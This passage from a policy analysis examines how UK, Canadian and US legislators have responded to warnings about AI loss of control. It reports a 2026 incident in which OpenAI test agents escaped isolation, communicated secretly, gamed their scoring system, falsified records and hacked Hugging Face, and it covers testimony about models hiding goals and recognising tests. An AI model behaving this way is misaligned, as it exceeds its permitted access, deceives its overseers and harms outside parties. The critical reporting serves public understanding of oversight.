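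But ControlAI did not test a version without the word, so nobody knows whether a milder text would have attracted more signatures. Signing also commits an MP to less than it might seem. The sentence about extinction only describes what other people have said, so it is true even if they are wrong. The request for regulation repeats a promise from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without going beyond party policy. ControlAI itself wants a ban on developing superintelligence, but the statement does not mention one.

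### What the numbers measure

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three of those she met had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. The total of 125 signatures on 5 May comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. The signatories were 93 members at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

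They give a conversion rate of about 48.5% among members who had not supported the campaign before the meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so roughly a third or more of the 125 came some other way. Constituents' emails probably account for five to ten.

Many of the others may have signed because colleagues had. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Numbers then rose steadily with the briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters, who began to introduce other members, and growth sped up. MPs found it easier to join once they saw colleagues they trusted on the list. Most political campaigns succeed this way, but it means that a late signature is weaker evidence than an early one that the argument is persuasive.

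The conversion rate also covers only members who agreed to meet. Neither account gives the number who turned ControlAI down or never replied. Members willing to spend 45 minutes hearing about superintelligence are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, so the rate is not a reason to expect half of Parliament to sign.

García Martínez names two outside causes of the growth: the visible pace of AI and the spread of sexualised deepfakes. She says the deepfakes led some members to doubt that existing law was adequate and to look more closely at AI. If she is right, a present harm drew legislators' attention to extinction, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. She is an interested party, however, and does not say how many members responded this way.

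### A survey at Harvard

Signatures do not show whether a briefing changed what anyone believed. The nearest evidence is from a lay audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

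Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, they gave a median in the 40–60% range beforehand and in the 60–80% range afterwards. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Newcomers moved most:

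| Familiarity with the arguments, by own account | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Most of the legislators García Martínez met would probably belong near the top of this table, so the result is consistent with her experience that people can walk into a meeting knowing little and leave as supporters. It does not show whether the newcomers' new estimates were better than their old ones. The experts' slight movement in the other direction is weak evidence on that question, because it comes from two people and could easily be chance.

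The audience was also unusual, having chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority (96% did afterwards). Their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not ask the researchers to assume unimpeded development. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, and it did not survey the audience again a month later. One of its two authors gave the talk whose effect it measured.

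Confidence also rose, most among people with little prior knowledge. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It is also a reason for caution, because an hour with one advocate and a moderator is little basis for more confidence on a question where experts disagree so widely.

### Comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and judged it among the fastest and most economical they had found. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism, but they end the post by recommending more money for ControlAI.

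The monthly rates below are calculated from their figures.

| Campaign | Support gathered | Time | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
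| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Results UK | Over 375 parliamentarians in all-party groups | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 signatures on a Commons motion | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable |

ControlAI gathered signatories at an impressive pace for a campaign with about three full-time parliamentary advisers and an unfamiliar subject. Of the campaigns with comparable figures, only the Big Ask was faster. But ControlAI's narrow lead over the People's Pledge depends on counting from December 2024, and García Martínez says that ControlAI began asking for signatures that September. Counting from September gives a rate of about 6.3 a month over 20 months, slightly below that of the People's Pledge.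 The People's Pledge also recruited only MPs, whereas fewer than 50 of ControlAI's signatories are MPs.

The paper also rates how much each campaign asked of its supporters, giving ControlAI "high" and the People's Pledge "moderate". These ratings are debatable, since 81 Conservative MPs defied their party in October 2011 to vote for a referendum, and nobody has yet had to defy a party over ControlAI's statement.

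Signing does not commit a member to vote a particular way. The 32 signatories in devolved legislatures cannot vote on Westminster bills, and the MPs make up about 7% of the Commons. The Big Ask did far better by this measure. It had help from more than 100 organisations and some 200,000 letter-writers, and its climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the launch, which is less time than ControlAI has now had.

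ControlAI faces strong competition for ministers' attention. One count found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is not like-for-like, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers. But ministers decide which bills the government introduces, and on this evidence they heard about AI mostly from the industry.

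### Two debates in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first Lords debate on 8 January 2026 by thanking ControlAI for its support. His starting point was MI5's warning about autonomous AI. He wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international ban. Twelve peers and a minister spoke in under an hour, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. The debate ended without a vote, as debates of this kind do.

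Peers repeated ControlAI's talking points. Lord Goldsmith quoted the line about understanding 3% of how AI works, and Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI instead of building it piece by piece. In a more cautious briefing, the House of Lords Library had also told peers that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. None of the peers who warned about superintelligence mentioned the agreement about existing systems.

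Three others raised different points. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and talked about how an economy that relies on AI would cope with power cuts and severed cables. Baroness Kidron thought Britain was already losing control by depending on a few American suppliers whose systems the state could not inspect or stop using. In her view, control over AI would be lost because "no one is responsible", not because AI suddenly became clever. Baroness Harding suggested copying the Warnock committee of the 1980s, which proposed a 14-day limit on human embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days.

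Lord Leong, answering for the government, agreed that AI had to stay within human control and said that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030. He pointed to the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which had tested more than 30 models, and to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable. But he did not mention extinction or take up Fairfax's proposed ban. He said that most AI should be regulated where people use it. When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this let the developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation, Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

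The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that rival countries can agree to give up something dangerous. Of the ten peers who made speeches, five supported a moratorium or ban (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, with President Trump in the White House. The other four opposed the idea or thought it would not work.

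Lord Markham made the main practical objection. He said North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons even though they need enriched uranium and huge facilities, and that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. He argued that a one-sided moratorium would therefore leave the development of superintelligence to rogue states or al-Qaeda. Three weeks earlier, however, Goldsmith had argued that governments could monitor the scarce chip-making machines and massive data centres on which the most advanced systems depend.

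For systems like today's, Goldsmith has the stronger argument, since a terrorist group could hardly conceal or afford the computing power. Markham's objection would be stronger if training costs fell sharply. It also applies to a one-sided halt, but Hunt had asked for an international one.

Some speakers got their facts wrong, and nobody corrected them. Peers had four minutes each, so they had little chance to question one another. Lord Strasburger said a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In AI Impacts' larger survey a year later, the share was about half at most. The Bishop of Hereford said early "super AI" had threatened its programmers with blackmail, but the models in such tests were ordinary ones placed in a fictional company. Clement-Jones said every country signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within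 two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied without using the word "moratorium" that she could not speculate about legislation before the government announced it. She argued that Britain would be safest if it led the world in developing and deploying AI. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported this argument as a way of dismissing Hunt's proposal. The argument has some force, because a country with its own expertise can test models and influence standards. But she took for granted that more capable AI will remain controllable, which Hunt was questioning.

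Ministers' shorter answers were not entirely consistent. On 26 January Lloyd told peers that people still disputed whether superintelligence was achievable (Hansard, 2026). Eight days later Leong said that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard, 2026). Both statements can be true, but a government that believed the second would have more reason to act quickly.

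One politician, Viscount Camrose, does seem to have changed his position. As minister for AI, he resisted new statutory rules. ControlAI now lists him among its supporters, whose statement asks for binding regulation. His views may have changed less than this suggests, because he no longer has to defend a government's policy.

### An emergency shutdown power

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped draft it, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment, NC12, would have let the technology secretary order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also have required ministers to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

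The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives part of the definition. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had helped to compromise a network, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means". Severe consequences, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or harm to human life, would also have to be reasonably likely.

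This is careful drafting, because nobody would have to decide in an emergency whether the system was acting on its own or for a hacker. A member who thought loss of control was fantasy could therefore still support the power. But the power would work only after something had gone wrong, and a British minister cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. The Lords committee's 2024 proposal, which would have let officials suspend a model's release, could have prevented some emergencies.

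The House had not yet considered NC12 on 3 June. It debated the bill on 16 June, and members voted on three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. One, which would have required a strategy on dependence on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77. NC12 probably went no further, since an amendment with about a dozen named supporters rarely gets into a government bill, but its exact fate is unconfirmed.

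The bill then went to the Lords, where Kidron and Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether its definition of a digital service included AI agents and language models. They explain this purpose in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

MPs discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, on 10 December 2025. By May 2026 the committee that allocates backbenchers' time had approved another debate there, on the risks of advanced AI. Westminster Hall debates let members question a minister at length but cannot change a law. ControlAI has also drafted a bill and is looking for an MP to introduce it.

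Meanwhile, the law the statement asks for has become less likely. Labour repeated its manifesto promise in the King's Speech of July 2024, and in March 2025 a minister said a public consultation would follow in due course. By June, according to a *Guardian* report cited by the Lords Library, ministers had put off a short AI bill in favour of a broader one in the next parliamentary session. Asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Hansard. ControlAI's list of supporters grew during most of this retreat, but that has not yet been enough to make ministers keep the promise.

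### Hearings in Canada

ControlAI used the same approach in Canada with a single member of staff, who met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza and the co-author. They credit these meetings with several parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, makes a similar claim in a post as Andrea (2026). He names seven witnesses:

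- himself and a colleague, Samuel, from ControlAI
- Malo Bourgon of MIRI
- Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute
- Connor Leahy, co-author of *The Compendium*, from which García Martínez takes the phrase "grown, not built"
- David Krueger, an AI researcher

At least five of the seven spoke for organisations that campaign against the development of superintelligence. If members heard nobody else, the hearings had the same weakness as the US Senate session of July 2023, where no witness disputed the danger. Miotti says there were other witnesses, but he was summarising his year's achievements as a campaigner and had little reason to list his opponents. He also doesn't mention what members asked, or any committee report or government response.

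His post therefore shows that these advocates put their case to Canadian legislators, but not that they persuaded any. Canadian committees publish transcripts, which would be much better evidence than a campaign's own summary. The most useful passages would be any where a member asked how experiments on existing models support a forecast of extinction, or where a sceptic answered that question.

ControlAI's Canadian campaign also goes further than the British one, seeking to prohibit the development of superintelligence, while the British statement calls only for regulation. A Canadian legislator who backs a ban takes a clearer position than a British one who signs the statement, and would find that position harder to explain away when a bill came to a vote.

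## The United States Congress, 2025 to 2026

Sam Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, two years after asking a subcommittee for a licensing agency. By then members of Congress talked about AI mostly as a race against China, and loss of control came up only occasionally, usually in discussions of national security. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into another company, and by mid-September dozens of members were calling for urgent action. These events allow a comparison of one legislature before and after a real incident, but an imperfect one, because alarming warnings from Anthropic's staff and a midterm election followed the incident within four months.

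### The race against China

The Senate Commerce Committee devoted its May 2025 hearing to "winning the AI race". Its Republican chair, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking President Biden's executive order on AI, which he thought treated the technology as dangerous. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that he called standards a "code word for regulation" and guidance documents "something out of Orwell". He considered even testing programmes unnecessary at best. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, talked about research money and infrastructure rather than arguing with him directly. She regretted that two bills from the previous Congress had cleared committee but not become law. One would have authorised the government's AI Safety Institute to develop standards, and the other would have set up a certification regime.

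Altman suggested that senators could trust the industry to find the right standards and guardrails by itself. He may have moved away from his 2023 position partly because of his audience, as a witness gains little by asking Cruz for a regulator. A senator who had based a bill on Altman's 2023 testimony could no longer count on OpenAI's support.

Senators asked about privacy, independent audits and labels for AI-generated content, but much of the session concerned chips, infrastructure and export controls. If any topic displaced loss of control that day, it was competition with China rather than bias or fraud.

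The subject could also come up through national security. Mitre (2025) presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025 on behalf of RAND, a research organisation. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million excellent programmers at the touch of a button. His main concern was the balance between cyberattack and defence, which a senator could take seriously without having a view on extinction.

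In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and warned about a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked a more searching question, about the strategic surprise that might follow if AI took over AI research. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi, who wants legislators to take extinction seriously, thought that Moran got a real answer but complained that the members were still obsessed with beating China. Moran later became a sponsor of the main House bill on loss of control.

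Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's 2023 framework never became a detailed bill. In 2025 they proposed a narrower measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), these could include loss of control, a foreign adversary's use of a system as a weapon, and serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets.

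That definition lets members with different worries support the same bill, but it would be hard to apply. Laboratory staff can test whether a model will try to escape from a closed computer system, but they have no comparable test for whether it will erode the labour market, because that depends on what thousands of employers do with it.

### Debt, electricity and foreign software

In 2026 some committees turned to the economy. A Commerce subcommittee called its March hearing "Less Hype, More Help". The title suggests a preference for practical uses over predictions, but it is little evidence of what the witnesses argued.

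On 4 June a House subcommittee on cybersecurity discussed AI agents. In the transcript, Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, an opening statement describes software that plans and acts on its own as a new "attack surface", meaning another way for attackers to get into a network. It also warns about coding tools built on foreign models that Americans cannot fully vet, though the agents in the news less than seven weeks later belonged to an American company.

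A week after that hearing, the Senate Banking Committee held one called "AI and the American Dream". In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke about electricity bills, debt, jobs and the sale of advanced chips to China, but not about loss of control. She said that residential electricity prices had risen by more than 16% since Trump took office, and that AI companies were borrowing up to a trillion dollars or more to pay for data centres and chips.

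Warren's argument about debt is easy to follow without knowing anything about AI. The companies borrow from private credit funds, which borrow from banks, so if AI revenues disappoint, the losses could spread through the financial system. She asked Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, what would happen to families with no money in AI. Myers West, whose research group is critical of the industry, expected layoffs, damage to pensions and possibly a credit freeze, with the worst effects on people already struggling. In its summary of her testimony, the AI Now Institute (2026) adds that the industry endangers the economy and the public whether or not there is a bubble.

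Neither a crash caused by AI debt nor a loss of control had happened, so this was partly a contest between two forecasts. The financial forecast has advantages in a hearing because senators remember 2008, can look up how much a company owes, and can demand a short answer. Warren got a clearer result than any question about loss of control would have produced when she asked the four witnesses whether they would support a government bailout of AI companies. Two said no immediately and the other two hedged, which put all four positions on the record in about a minute. *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) gives the whole exchange.

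### The breach at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI later said the models had also accessed accounts on four other public services, but it found no wider damage there.

METR, the non-profit that had advised Californian legislators on the cost of safety tests, published an independent assessment on 26 August. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment. According to MeriTalk (2026), METR's main findings were that more than 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and worked together to fool the system that scored their performance. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly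 to learn how the scoring worked. Some also falsified records of their actions, though METR found this only on a small scale.

OpenAI did not intend any of this, and it happened outside the artificial scenarios that make much laboratory evidence hard to interpret. The agents were trying to score well by the wrong means, like the agent in the coin experiment, but they were far more capable. Their concealment also fits the claim that a system may resist correction.

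OpenAI had designed the evaluation to push models towards advanced hacking, which makes the break-in less surprising but doesn't explain why the agents coordinated without permission or hid what they had done. The incident fits only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside human direction, and nobody stopped them in time, but OpenAI later contained them. The breach is much weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, and it has no direct bearing on extinction.

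METR's review focused on 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The review also did not establish when OpenAI first knew.

### A shutdown power with a gap

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security power to intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Federal bills rarely tie a government power to a phrase from the AI safety literature.

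Developers would have to keep the ability to slow or stop their systems. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days to the department, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill applies to any system that costs more than $100 million to train at commercial prices and earned the operator offering it to others at least $500 million in the previous year.

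The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the incident that made it famous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and covers only systems offered to other people. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran are unlikely to have written the whole bill in two days, so they had probably drafted most of it with released products in mind. The revenue test could also exclude a company's newest model if officials treated it as a separate system, because that model would have earned nothing the year before.

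A kill switch is also useful only if it still works. It would help with a system that is causing damage on its developer's own computers, but not with one that has copied itself elsewhere. It is a sensible precaution against the kind of early, limited loss of control seen in July, if Congress removes the exclusion for tests.

Others wanted checks before release. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed mandatory security audits by accredited auditors. Even before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had called for the National Security Agency to test the most powerful models, and the breach gave him a better example to support his proposal.

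### Coxon's warning

On 8 September, seven weeks after the disclosure, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. His warning about extinction spread quickly. Evan Hubinger backed it, as did another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, adds that Coxon had worked there for only four months and gave up his equity when he left.

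Coxon gave up equity, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but four months is a short time to learn a company's secrets. His public warning was about what his colleagues believed and included no new test result or incident. METR's assessment, two weeks earlier, had included both, yet Solender traces the sudden alarm in Congress to Coxon. Members may have found a resignation easier to grasp than a technical report, and the report had prepared them to believe him.

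Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Moran was calmer, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulating AI was straightforward compared with fixing the deficit. House Republican leaders showed no such urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres.

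A Democrat who was the ranking member of a committee, meaning its most senior member from the minority party, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who came with such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This reaction counts directly against Nate Soares's advice that witnesses should say exactly how frightened they are.

One anonymous lawmaker cannot settle that dispute, but public statements are a poor guide too. A member who thinks the warnings are silly has little reason to post about it two months before an election, so there may be more such sceptics than press reports suggest. The ranking member, who had dismissed the prediction without planning to examine the argument for it, also said it would be a waste for staff to spend time learning extensively about AI, and supported a select committee that could do the work instead.

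### Hawley's letter and Sanders's briefing

The day after Coxon's post, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI with a six-page letter to Altman. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that the letter contained 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. Senators of both parties sent the company separate queries, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

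Hawley cited warnings about existential risk, then asked about banks, utilities, personal data and who pays for the damage. He asked for a full timeline of the breach, the identity of every model involved, application logs and source code. He also asked why the outside reviewers could not question the model behind 95% of the attack activity. These are good questions because OpenAI can answer them and others can check the answers.

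Hawley accused OpenAI of letting the evaluations continue even though it knew its agents were misbehaving. METR's assessment cannot confirm this, and Hawley admitted that the assessment's scope was limited. The documents he demanded might show whether he is right, but it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI handed them all over.

Senator Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* notes that the programme included nobody from the leading AI companies, and describes the three speakers as having no direct stake in the rules. That description is too generous to Tegmark, because his institute campaigns for such rules.

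Cotra may have been the most useful speaker, because she could describe an investigation instead of a forecast. Outside researchers had also found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, which no monitoring system had caught. But the briefing was closed, so outsiders cannot check what the speakers said. The same is true of ControlAI's briefings in Westminster and Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios.

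### "Rogue AI"

The first hearing focused on the breach took place on 30 September. Hawley chaired it as head of the Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The census remit was relevant because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the Census Bureau's website. The official hearing page, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), gives the full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks".

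Chris Painter, by now METR's president, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, so roughly one in eight joined the message board, and more than half of those took part in the attack. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the break-in "just an offshoot" of this larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

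Daniel Kokotajlo made the broader argument. He forecast AI progress at OpenAI until he resigned, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he now runs a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. His five-minute spoken statement, published as Kokotajlo (2026) in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, includes all four steps of the loss-of-control argument.

He said OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence by automating AI research, and guessed they had about a 50% chance of automating that research by the end of 2028. AI systems, he said, already sometimes pursued goals nobody had given them and hid it. Once AI did the research, people would be like a company's board of directors, dependent on the AI's explanations of what was happening. Oversight would also get harder, because models were increasingly recognising tests, becoming better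 hackers and producing reasoning that people found harder to read.

Kokotajlo presented his date as a personal guess, which many witnesses don't do. He was less careful when he said that behaviour in evaluations would soon be almost no evidence about behaviour in new situations. Existing research shows only that models' awareness of being tested makes good results less reassuring. His remark that the agents apparently had reasonable scores on alignment evaluations supports his point better. He didn't mention extinction in his spoken statement, so a senator could follow the whole argument to "a recipe for disaster" without deciding whether everyone would die.

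He had two proposals:

- Companies should open up to investigators. METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents, and he compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.
- Companies should use less of their computing power for AI research. Citing recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of theirs on it, he suggested a share of, for example, 10%. The rest could go to safety work, useful products and lower prices.

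Congress could act on the first proposal without agreeing on any forecast. The second is more novel and much harder to enforce, because officials would have to decide which computing counts as AI research. Improving a model's ability to find its own bugs, for instance, might count as either safety work or a step towards automation. Kokotajlo did offer a test, saying that a real slowdown should visibly slow measured progress towards automated research. By that standard, he said, the chief executives who had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" had not yet done so.

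Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, wanted independent evaluations throughout development. He also asked companies to preserve "chain of thought", the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts, for people to inspect. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away models were from reasoning in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months", because researchers had seen it in an OpenAI model the previous year. He said that nobody had a reliable technical solution. In an exchange that lasted seconds, he had disclosed something a member could understand and an independent laboratory could check.

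Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described a danger that doesn't require loss of control. An attacker had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said many American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks. Giving them more help would be worthwhile whether the next attacker was a criminal using a chatbot or an AI agent that nobody had authorised.

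None of the five witnesses had come to argue that the fear of loss of control was mistaken. Blumenthal's July 2023 hearing had the same gap. It mattered less for testimony about a documented event than for the forecast of automated research by 2028, which someone who expected slower progress should have challenged.

Altman did not appear. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only five days before the hearing, and mentioned dozens of recent meetings with members of both parties. Private meetings can't replace testimony, because nobody outside can compare what the company told one senator with what it told another. Altman's absence also meant that nobody on the panel could answer under oath for what OpenAI knew and when.

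### If you break it, you pay for it

Hawley used the hearing to argue for liability, telling the subcommittee, "If you break it, you pay for it." The day before, he had announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. He had already preferred lawsuits to a new agency in 2023.

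Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law offered some remedies, such as negligence and product-liability claims in state courts and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. He warned that criminal law fits badly because many offences require proof that a person intended them. He wanted new legislation because courts might otherwise produce years of confusing decisions. For cases in which an agent hurts or kills someone, or damages critical infrastructure, he thought Congress should look at strict liability.

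Suppose an agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under Hawley's approach, the family would have to show that the developer had been reckless, for example by ignoring earlier signs of trouble, while under Ohm's they would only have to show that the agent had caused the death. Hawley's rule would make the developer's internal records decisive, such as the ones he had demanded from OpenAI, and that would burden anyone who couldn't get them. But Ohm's strict liability might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because the breach injured nobody and a site for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure.

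Without waiting for either rule, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing. It asked the court to forbid the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious but called the suit "completely without merit".

### The dispute over China

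Most Republicans on the subcommittee returned to the argument from May 2025. Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the country had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that if America paused, China would not. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also feared that America could fall behind if it slowed down, and felt caught "between a rock and a hard place".

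Gallego doubted this and asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let AI agents "go crazy" in an economy it controls closely. He was right that a ruling party obsessed with order has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI. But Beijing could publicly ban rogue agents while secretly pushing its laboratories to build more capable models, and it might misjudge the danger just as American companies had.

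Ernst's objection applies to a pause, and perhaps to Kokotajlo's limit on research computing. It is much weaker against incident reports, outside investigators or liability, which let companies continue their work. Ashley Moody, another Florida Republican, seemed to see room for such measures. She raised fraud and harm to children, then asked the witnesses about transparency and incident reporting. The hearing also covered present harms, then, and discussion of them turned to some of the same remedies.

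### The accord and the ban

President Trump preferred a promise, and on 29 September he signed an accord on "super intelligence" with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. He had told the United Nations a week earlier that American government documents would use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so in the accord it means AI in general, not AI that outperforms the best humans.

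The companies promised to set up internal controls and let internal and external auditors assess their safety. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the standards as voluntary. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the hearing the next day, said Congress could not rely on such commitments.

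On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had gone to the opposite extreme with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of AI had set rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thought an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current course (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

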